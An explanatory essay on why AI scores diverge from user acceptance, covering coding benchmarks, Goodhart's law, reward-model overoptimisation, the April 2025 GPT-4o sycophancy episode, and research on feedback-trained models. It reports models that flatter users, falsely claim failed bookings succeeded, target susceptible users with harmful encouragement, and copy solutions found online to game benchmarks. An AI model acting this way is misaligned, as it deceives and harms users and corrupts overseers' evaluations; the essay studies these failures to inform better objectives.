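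The 69% and the 19.4% are not directly comparable. The 16 doctors were volunteers from a mailing list of 1,189 addresses, and the researchers had excluded about a third of the messages because nobody could judge the replies without more information. A busy clinician also has to decide whether reading and editing a draft is quicker than typing a reply. The median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one, so the drafts saved little time.

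*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found a similar pattern in other research. Clinicians often rated AI replies as highly as human ones, but few used them in live trials. But *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at a Dutch hospital used the draft for 58% of their replies, although they spent about as much time on their messages overall.

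### Three causes of a gap

An AI's output can pass a test and still be rejected because the test omits something users need. In one FrontierCode task described by Lu and colleagues, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the old output. The program printed the right text, so it would pass a test of its behaviour. But if a programmer later changed where the new function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. Under the maintainer's criteria, code with this flaw should not be merged.

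The score can also be noisy. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro to replace SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they fail correct solutions. Others check so little that incomplete solutions pass.

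The pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the total. Rerunning the tests would not reveal these errors, because a faulty test gives the same wrong result each time, just as an autorefractor can be consistently wrong about one person's eyes.

Even a complete and accurate score may not predict acceptance if users want different things from one another. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected three clinicians' replies to each of 40 messages. They calculated that using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would save only 24% of the editing, and that drafts from the best AI models would save 25% to 26%. In the New York study, doctors favoured shorter drafts and support staff favoured more empathetic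 ones, so a single style of draft would suit many of them poorly.

Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that models need to adapt to individual clinicians. That would work only if each clinician's preferences are fairly stable. A clinician who answered the same message a week later might write something quite different, and no model could learn to predict that variation. The study did not measure this variation, and none of the glasses trials made the comparable check of giving people two identical pairs.

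METR's 68% has the same ambiguity. The maintainers may have judged inconsistently, or each may have applied firm standards that differed from those of the people who originally merged the code. Researchers could find out by having maintainers review some changes twice and having several maintainers review the same changes. If a maintainer gave different verdicts on the same change, the judgements would be noisy. A different score for each project or person might help if each maintainer's verdicts were stable but differed from the others'.

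### Why a correlated score is not safe to maximise

Test results do help predict acceptance. When maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests, in a study by METR, they found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid code for only one of 27 problems. Such scores are useful for filtering out bad work. But developers also use scores to choose the best of many outputs and to train models, and those uses depend on whether the highest scores still indicate the best work.

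Suppose a program scores draft replies to patients by counting how many of ten useful elements each draft contains, such as an explanation of a test result or advice on when to call back. Ten clinicians then say whether they would use each draft.

| Elements in the draft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who would use it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

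Each of the first eight elements makes the draft more useful, but the last two make it too long. The correlation between score and acceptance is 0.79 across all ten drafts, yet only four clinicians would use the top-scoring draft, fewer than would use the draft with half its score. If the model normally wrote drafts with no more than eight elements, its developer would see a correlation of 0.996 and get no warning before training led the model to include more.

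This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms. The drafts illustrate the extremal form, in which a relationship that holds over the ordinary range does not hold at the extremes.

The regressional form comes from noise. The highest-scoring output is likely to be good, but its score is probably also too high by chance. The formula for the best partial prescription also gives the size of this effect. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 100 outputs will typically score about 3.5 above average but be only about 1.8 better. Choosing it therefore gives about half the improvement its score indicates.

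In the causal form, the score and the quality share a cause, so raising one does not raise the other. Careful programmers may write both good code and long explanations of it, but training an agent to write longer explanations would not improve its code. In the adversarial form, the agent games the score. METR excluded several of its 2025 runs because the agent had found the human solution online. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition scores runs zero if they are flagged for unfair internet use.

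Early experiments showed that too much optimisation can make a language model's answers worse. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge an answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. When the researchers selected the best of several answers, the large model's score R followed this curve:

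R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers had moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, beyond which the answers are worse than with no optimisation. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. No people judged the answers, so the experiment shows how the smaller models departed from the large one, not from human opinion.

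Later work has looked at how to delay the fall. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new outputs tended to reduce over-optimisation, although each round brought a smaller improvement. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to reward models that cannot reliably distinguish excellent answers from very good ones. The same problem appears in the table, where the program ranks the two highest-scoring drafts above one that more clinicians would use.

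In coding, developers can also train models directly on test results. METR warned in 2025 that pushing up such scores might encourage cheating without making the models correspondingly more useful. If so, test scores should rise faster than maintainers' acceptance. In METR's 2026 data, the corrected test scores rose faster by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than the test scores. The maintainers also judged the newest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, capable of longer tasks than the oldest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap may have been widening, but acceptance had not fallen, unlike the large reward model's scores in the 2022 experiments.

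## What happens when AI is trained on user approval

If tests miss part of what users want, a developer could train a model on users' ratings. Users rate answers for free and in large numbers, and they are the people the developer wants to satisfy. But a model can raise its ratings by hiding its failures or changing what users believe and want, as well as by giving better answers.

### From a thumbs-up to a reward

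OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it.

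Developers can turn user ratings into a reward in two ways. They can train a reward model on the ratings, then use it to score answers that no user has seen. Or they can train on the rated conversations themselves, making liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely. Neither method captures why the user clicked, so a thumbs-up from someone who learned something counts the same as one from someone who felt flattered.

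The weight on user ratings therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the developer's main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users would approve of the candid answer 50% of the time and the flattering one 80% of the time. If w is the weight on user ratings, the total rewards are:

Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.6 + 0.2w

The candid answer has the higher total when w is below 0.4, and the flattering answer does when w is above 0.4. Raising w from 0.35 to 0.45 therefore makes training favour the flattering answer instead of the candid one, even though each total changes by only 0.02 or 0.03.

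### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar may have happened to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode.

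The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company reported no experiment that removed only the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

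The automatic evaluations OpenAI ran before releasing the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later described this as "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a weak check because thumbs-up ratings were both part of the training reward and one of the trial's measures of success. A model that had learned to attract undeserved approval would have scored well on both the reward and the trial. An eye test that starts from the machine's prescription has the same weakness, because the machine's error can carry over into the result.

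In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when user trials looked good. It described thumbs ratings as often useful and did not promise to stop using them.

### Models that learn whom to mislead

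*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens in four settings when approval is the only reward. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

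| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling | Encouraged the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking with a tool that failed | Not mentioning the error | Claimed the booking had succeeded, or steered the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | Left out the dangers |
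| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agreed with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. It also emerged in larger models from another family, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

In one version of the personal-problem setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. A simple calculation shows when such targeting pays. Suppose a harmful answer gains g rating points with a susceptible user and loses l points with anyone else. If p is the probability that the user is susceptible, the harmful answer raises the expected rating when:

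pg > (1 − p)l

If g and l are equal, p must exceed 50%. At a base rate of 2%, the odds that a user is susceptible are 1 to 49, so passing that threshold requires a clue that is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others. The profiles given to the model in the experiment included such a clue: they described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

Williams and colleagues found that the model could also use less obvious clues. In one test, the susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target those who liked red. In another, the opening messages gave no clue, so the model had to tell users apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others. Because half the users in these tests were susceptible, the results do not show that a model could pick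 out susceptible users from such faint clues if they made up only 2% of the group.

Targeted harm is hard to see in an average. If 2% of users are susceptible and a model harms all of them and nobody else, only 2% of its conversations are harmful. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original.

The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the personal-problem setting, but it made the model look safer on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. In the booking setting, though, it led the model to stop falsely claiming to have made bookings and start talking users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect.

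The users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show what training on approval can produce, but not how often it would happen in a real product. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which training on feedback from real evaluators led models to mislead those evaluators on factual and coding questions.

### Sycophancy in recent models

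People seem to reward sycophancy when they ask for personal advice. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford, which compared 11 AI models with people answering the same requests for advice. The people endorsed the asker's behaviour 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. The study also used about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

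The study also included experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise, but they trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Training on these participants' approval would have made the model more sycophantic.

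Reddit's commenters may be wrong, especially since they hear only one side. One benchmark used in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does not rely entirely on their verdicts. It has 1,591 pairs of posts, and each pair describes one conflict from both sides. A model that tells each party they did nothing wrong is probably being sycophantic, whoever was at fault. *SPINE* (2026) measures how models respond when a user keeps pressing them over many turns, and separates models that abandon a correct position from those that were wrong at the start.

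Even careful tests may not capture the answers the public sees. Researchers usually test models through a programming interface, while consumer chatbots add their own instructions and filters. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) warns that these additions can change the answers.

Sycophancy has outlasted many other faults in language models. Gubailovsky (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague tested 50 widely cited quirks of language models by repeating the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared from the newer models, but three had grown stronger, including sycophancy. This trend alone does not show that training on approval causes sycophancy, since models can also pick it up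 from the text they first learn from.

### Immediate and considered judgements

Asking users about an answer after they have seen its results might avoid some of these problems, because people's choices in the moment often differ from what serves them over time. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a randomised experiment from before the 2018 US elections in which people who gave up Facebook for a time followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. They also cite evidence that people often plan to wait for a larger reward, then take a smaller one when it is immediately available.

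Later judgements can still be wrong. People who felt better without Facebook might, on reflection, have preferred to stay better informed. Waiting helps when it reveals consequences, such as headaches from a lens that looked crisp at first, but it can make a judgement less reliable if the product has changed the person's standards.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in preference, which an AI should follow, from changes it might ignore. An AI could aim for what people prefer after weighing all the information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this is only a partial solution. It works when people are finding out what they wanted all along. But if someone's values change, the new ones may be no better informed than the old, so more information cannot show which the AI should serve.

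### Changing the user instead of the answer

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed rule for scoring what a system does. In this model, the score depends on a person's state of mind, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences, and the system's actions can change that state. The paper defines a system as influencing someone if her way of judging things develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

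Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his current standards, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories H times gives a total of:

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

The total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment over three or more steps will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he would have objected at the start.

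Ratings given after an answer make the incentive stronger. Carroll and colleagues, who compare eight possible objectives, liken the standard way of training language models on human feedback to judging everything by the person's final state of mind. By that standard, converting Bob is worthwhile after a single step because the converted Bob approves.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
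|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Rules out help to improve on that development |
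| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version of the person, none of whom may end up worse off than under inaction | May permit only inaction |

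All eight either allow influence that people might reject or are too cautious to be useful. The mathematics also cannot distinguish good influence from bad. The numbers could be the same if Bob were a reluctant pupil who came to love algebra, a change most people would approve of. Developers therefore have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so developers should set limits on it instead of trying to prevent it. One of their proposed limits is "reflective endorsement":

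D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D measures how much the person would then prefer a different course of events, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will allow. The converted Bob is content, so his case passes. Kanwal and Tran intend other limits to guard against manipulation, including limits on how far a system may shift someone's beliefs or preferences, but someone still has to decide where to set them.

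There is better evidence that models trained on approval learn to deceive than that they learn to change people's values. Williams and colleagues describe most of what they saw as exploiting flaws in users' feedback, not as changing users in deeper or more lasting ways. They also tried longer conversations of up to ten steps, to allow more time for slow influence, but training became unstable and the models did not become noticeably more harmful. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. This shows that software can influence people without arguing with them, but the changes were chosen by the experimenters, not found by an algorithm optimizing for approval.

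### Where the comparison with glasses fails

A lens cannot flatter its wearer or claim to have booked a flight. But it does affect how she judges it. By Carroll's definition, even a pair of glasses influences its wearer, because after a few weeks she may accept a view that first made her dizzy. The difference between adaptation and persuasion is easier to see if approval has two parts:

approval = v(e(x))

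Here x is the lens or the answer, e is how it seems to the person, and v is how much she values what she perceives. Adaptation changes e but not v. A floor that seemed to slope last week now looks level, and she wanted a level floor all along. Persuasion can change v, as when Bob comes to want conspiracy theories. It can also change e by altering what someone believes about the answer, as a false claim about a booking does. The false claim makes e less accurate, whereas adaptation usually makes e more accurate, because the floor really is level.

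Adaptation can also hide a fault. People get used to blur, and a driver who no longer notices it may be happy with glasses that are too weak. This still differs from persuasion by an AI in two ways. Nobody adjusts the driver's lenses each day to make her less critical, whereas training on approval reinforces any answer that makes users less critical. An eye chart can also measure her blur because its letters have right answers, but there is no such test for a chatbot's advice on whether to leave a job.

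A prescription can also win undeserved approval in far fewer ways than a model's answer can. If an optometrist considers spheres within 1.00 D of the machine reading and cylinders up to 2.00 D, both in steps of 0.25 D, and axes in steps of 5°, there are about 2,600 possible lenses for each eye. Each can please the wearer only by changing what she sees. An answer with just 12 places where the model could choose between two words already has 4,096 versions.

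People usually notice bad glasses quickly. Half of the patients in the British recheck study complained within a week, although poor night vision or a raised risk of falling can go unnoticed for much longer. Problems with the GPT-4o update also became visible within days, probably because it changed the model's behaviour for many people at once. Harm to a small group of users, or advice that slowly damages a friendship, could take much longer to notice, and users might never connect the harm with the chatbot.

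In eye care, a professional who must act in the patient's best interests also reviews the measurement before the patient gets glasses. This protection is imperfect because optometrists may work for shops that sell glasses, and their reassurance can persuade a patient to keep a bad pair. OpenAI's expert testers had a similar role, but they judged the model as a whole before its release and could not check each answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to apologise to a friend usually gets an answer that no one else has reviewed.

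## How to specify an AI objective when acceptance is the criterion

If nobody reviews a chatbot's answer before the user reads it, the developer has to build some of what an optometrist does in eye care into the objective. The objective has to account for the measurement, the user's verdict, and harm the user may not notice.

Suppose a program drafts replies to patients' messages and a doctor decides whether to send them. Let x be a draft and m(x) its measured score, here the share of items on a checklist of relevant medical facts that the draft states correctly. Let A(x) be the probability that this doctor sends the draft and, weeks later, still thinks she was right to, knowing what it left out and how the patient fared.

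Requiring real use excludes a draft that reads well but leads to three confused phone calls, and requiring proper information excludes one she accepts only because she hasn't noticed a missing drug warning. But a system could still raise A by changing what she wants. Kanwal and Tran point out that an objective based on expressed preferences cannot distinguish respecting a person's agency from winning her compliance by shaping her wishes. A developer who uses A therefore needs separate limits on how the system influences what people want.

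### Four objectives compared

The program has written three drafts, with invented scores and acceptance rates.

| Draft | Measured score m | Acceptance A |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.95 | 60% |
| Plain | 0.90 | 80% |
| Brief | 0.70 | 85% |

| Objective | Draft selected |
|---|---|
| Maximise m | Detailed |
| Maximise immediate approval | Unknown, because A describes verdicts after use |
| Maximise predicted A | Brief |
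| Maximise predicted A, with m at least 0.80 and a limit on harm | Plain, if it meets the limit on harm |

The plain draft's acceptance is five points lower than the most accepted draft's, but its score is 0.20 higher. Any floor above 0.70 and up to 0.90 would select it, so the floor doesn't have to be exactly 0.80. A floor above 0.95 would rule out all three drafts, and the program would need a fallback, such as asking the doctor to write the reply herself.

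A floor on m is useful because predictions of A can be wrong and because the patient's interests count too. If the developer knew A exactly and only the doctor's interests counted, the floor could only make things worse, because it would sometimes block the draft the doctor would be happiest to have sent.

A common alternative to a floor is a weighted sum, (1 − w)m + wA, where m is the score and A is the acceptance rate. It selects the plain draft for any w between 0.2 and 0.8, but it also lets high acceptance make up for a poor score. At w = 0.5, a fourth draft with a score of 0.75 and 97% acceptance would total 0.86 and beat the plain draft's 0.85, even though its score is below the floor.

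In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested a weighted mixture on live users. They trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed and varying the weight on predicted Love.

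| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart at the end of a conversation, and the most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye at every turn. The paper's introduction says the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but its results contradict this. Han and colleagues suggest optimising for Love only among responses with a high helpfulness score, which would put a floor on m, but they did not test this.

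### Starting from the measurement and blending it with the outcome

Starting the eye test from the autorefractor reading saves time but can pull the result towards the machine's lens. In coding, tests can be a similar starting point, since METR found that they seldom reject valid code. A doctor who edits a draft may be pulled towards it in the same way, leaving in things she would never have written. This risk is inferred from the eye test, but developers could measure it by giving doctors different drafts for the same message and comparing the replies they send.

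Once some users have given their verdicts, the developer has to decide how far to rely on them and how far to rely on the measurement. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, answers this for A/B tests, in which a company gives a change to one random group of users and compares them with another group. The company measures the effect P on a sensitive proxy and the effect Y on the outcome it cares about, then combines them:

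Z = aP + (1 − a)Y

The company launches the change if Z is significantly above zero. Chou chooses a to give the largest expected gain in the outcome. For large enough tests, the best weights are approximately proportional to:

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ describes how the true effects on the two measures vary together across past tests, and Ω describes the noise from individual users. Γ is the covariance of each true effect with the true effect on the outcome, z sets how strict the launch threshold is, and n is the number of users in each group. As n grows, the noise term shrinks and weight moves from the proxy to the outcome. The partial-prescribing formula also gives less weight to a noisy measurement.

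With the figures in Chou's simulation, the formula gives the proxy 93% of the weight at 1,000 users per group, 37% at 5,000 and 11% at 20,000. These percentages depend on the units. True effects on the proxy in the simulation are typically ten times as large as those on the outcome, so even at 11% the proxy influences the decision slightly more than the outcome does.

Chou applied the method to 15 past A/B tests at Netflix, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the outcome. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays. At the median size of 5 million users per group, the best blend was 52% clicks. Below about 2 million, it was clicks alone, and at 25 million it was about 90% plays. The blend had a higher expected return than either measure alone, but Chou calculated that return from a model of the past tests, not from new tests decided by the blend. Plays are themselves a proxy for whether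 viewers are glad they watched.

More data can increase the harm from relying on a poor proxy. Chou simulated changes that had no effect on the outcome. Under the proxy-only rule, more of them were launched as the tests grew larger, unless the proxy and outcome were perfectly correlated. This is because a larger test is better at detecting a real effect on a proxy such as clicks, even when the change has no effect on an outcome such as plays.

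Blending can also fail in training. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares three rewards for a video recommender in live tests. Watch time rose by 0.54% with a reward model, 0.61% with direct user feedback and only 0.12% with a hybrid of the two, though the hybrid tied with direct feedback on videos viewed. This doesn't contradict Chou's method, which is used to decide whether to launch a finished change. But developers can't assume that a mixture of two useful signals will beat both.

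### Checking subgroups

An average can also hide a group for whom the measurement works badly. In Durr's trial, only the over-40s clearly preferred the lenses from the eye test, and in Williams and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot targeted the few susceptible users.

*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes checking for this problem by counting how often the proxy's effect within a group of users points in the opposite direction to the long-term effect on everyone. In 80 simulated A/B tests built from two public datasets, this happened in 13% of cases for advertising and 68% for video recommendations.

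These figures are hard to interpret. If a change helps most people but harms one group, a proxy that falls in that group is correct, but the check counts it as a failure. A better check would compare the proxy with the same group's long-term outcome. The method also doesn't correct for reversals that arise by chance in small groups. The video data groups users by activity level. If activity was measured during the test, the recommendations could have moved people between groups and created some of the reversals.

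Amudala also reports that decisions based on the best proxy agreed with the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time. But the long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising tests and 29 of the 30 video tests, so launching every change without looking at any data would have done equally well.

Subgroup checks require more users and more personal data. They also produce false alarms. If a developer tests 20 groups in which nothing is wrong, each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one alarm is 64%. Choosing a few groups in advance and testing any surprising result again with new users reduces this risk.

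### Asking users for verdicts

The eye test uses small comparisons that change one thing at a time where possible. AI developers already compare answers in pairs, and some control for irrelevant differences. METR hid which code came from AI. Han and colleagues kept the average length of responses almost constant, so the gain in Love reactions did not come from longer messages.

Text is harder to control than a lens because changing one feature often changes others. A developer could test 12 features with 12 one-feature comparisons, but only by assuming that the features don't affect one another. Even then, the developer would have to ask whether the user would keep the preferred answer.

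Asking people to judge after use would catch some problems that a quick comparison misses, as the trial of personalised glasses suggested. The evidence from AI is weaker. Han and colleagues found that a rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages people gave a Love reaction on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds of returning in the second week.

That correlation may not be causal, and even if it is, the effect here would be tiny. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the 28% gain raised the rate by 0.028 percentage points. By the same regression, that would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. Returning is also a poor substitute for A. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises models based on revealed preferences for treating addiction as a genuine preference. Asking people after use would avoid this mistake, but it takes weeks, and people may forget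 details or get used to a fault. We have no experiment showing that models trained on delayed verdicts serve users better, so the case for them rests mainly on analogy.

The developer also has to count people who leave without complaining. Recheck rates in eye care miss these people, and silence is far more common with chatbots. Han's reward model treated the 99.9% of messages without a heart as negative examples, whether the user had left satisfied, given up or never used reactions.

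Contacting a random sample of users would give a better estimate, even if some didn't reply. Suppose 60% reply and 80% of those have kept using the product. The share of the whole sample who kept using it is then between 48%, if none of the others did, and 88%, if all of them did. More reminders would narrow the range but annoy people. The survey should also ask why people stopped, because someone may leave a chatbot after it has solved their problem. The evidence that reactions are sparse comes from AI, but the expectation that following up with silent users would improve a model is inferred from glasses.

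### Limiting change and estimating the noise ceiling

The KL penalty, which developers use to discourage a model from moving far from its starting behaviour during training, looks similar to partial prescribing. Han and colleagues used one, but their chatbot still learned to say goodbye too often.

A KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its earlier version, whereas a partial prescription limits how far the patient's view moves from what she is used to. The AI equivalent of a partial prescription might be to introduce a new writing style gradually or let users keep the old one. The idea that this would increase acceptance rests only on the analogy with glasses. This approach would also preserve old faults for longer, just as repeated partial prescriptions can leave a patient's lenses too weak.

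Repeated eye tests and METR's review of human code both directly support estimating the noise ceiling. Without an estimate, a developer may mistake the judges' inconsistency for model error.

Repeated judgements can provide an estimate. Suppose each yes-or-no verdict has the same probability e of being a random error. Then:

Agreement between two verdicts by the same person = (1 − e)² + e²

Best possible agreement with one verdict = 1 − e

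If people repeat their own verdict 82% of the time, then e, the chance that a single verdict differs from their settled opinion, is 10%. Even a perfect predictor of that opinion would therefore match only 90% of single verdicts. Measuring e requires paying people to judge the same thing twice, with enough time between to forget the first answer.

Noise also affects which drafts clear the floor. If the measured score has a standard deviation of 0.05, a draft with a true score of exactly 0.80 will fail about half the time, and one slightly below the floor will often pass. Raising the measured threshold to 0.88 would stop about 95% of drafts with a true score of 0.80. The plain draft, at 0.90, would still pass, but the program would reject some drafts that are good enough.

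Even a large live test can measure a gain imprecisely. Han's team collected at least a million prompts for each version, yet the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% gain runs from about 1% to 19%. That interval assumes the prompts are independent, but one user may send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

All of these choices assume that the developer has written down roughly the right objective. Another approach lets the system stay uncertain about what people want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the objective a designer writes as evidence about the one she meant.

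In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt, and never thinks of lava. A robot that takes her objective literally may drive through lava because the objective contains no penalty for it. Inverse reward design instead considers many possible sets of true weights w and asks how well Alice's stated objective would serve each one on the maps she had in mind:

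P(w given the stated objective) ∝ P(w) × exp(βw·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of those weights before the robot sees the objective. φ counts the features, such as squares of grass, that the robot encounters when it follows the stated objective on Alice's maps. β reflects how well Alice designs objectives, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other stated objectives would have done. Alice's maps have no lava, so her objective leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before.

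Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot safe. Suppose crossing one square of lava saves time worth 2 points, and the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. The shortcut is then worth −8, 2 or 12 points compared with going round. The average is +2, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round, because the shortcut could be worth −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning, and their robot avoided lava more reliably than one that took the objective literally. Their robot did less well when a classifier had first sorted every square into the terrain types Alice knew about.

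A developer could treat m in the same way, trusting the score more for the kinds of output she had in mind when she designed it than for unfamiliar ones. Readings from an autorefractor calibrated on healthy young eyes deserve similar caution when the patient has cataracts. But a robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it would need to ask the designer questions.

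Assistance games make such questions part of the problem the assistant has to solve. A person and an assistant share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant learns about it from what she does, and it gains nothing by fooling her because its reward depends on her real goal, not on her rating. The eye test is similar because the examiner and patient both want good glasses, and the examiner learns more about what suits the patient from each comparison.

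In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. Each correct block earned a point and each incorrect one lost a point. A neural network predicted the design and the person's next actions, and a search algorithm used those predictions to plan. With a simulated person, the assistant cut the person's actions from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80%. It also helped real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. If the assistant built a wall too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

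Laidlaw and colleagues could train the assistant this way because they knew the correct house in every training game. They suggest that in coding, a set of tests could represent the person's goal. But the assistant's goal would then omit whatever the tests omit, including the readability and conventions that maintainers care about. The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave, or it will misinterpret their actions.

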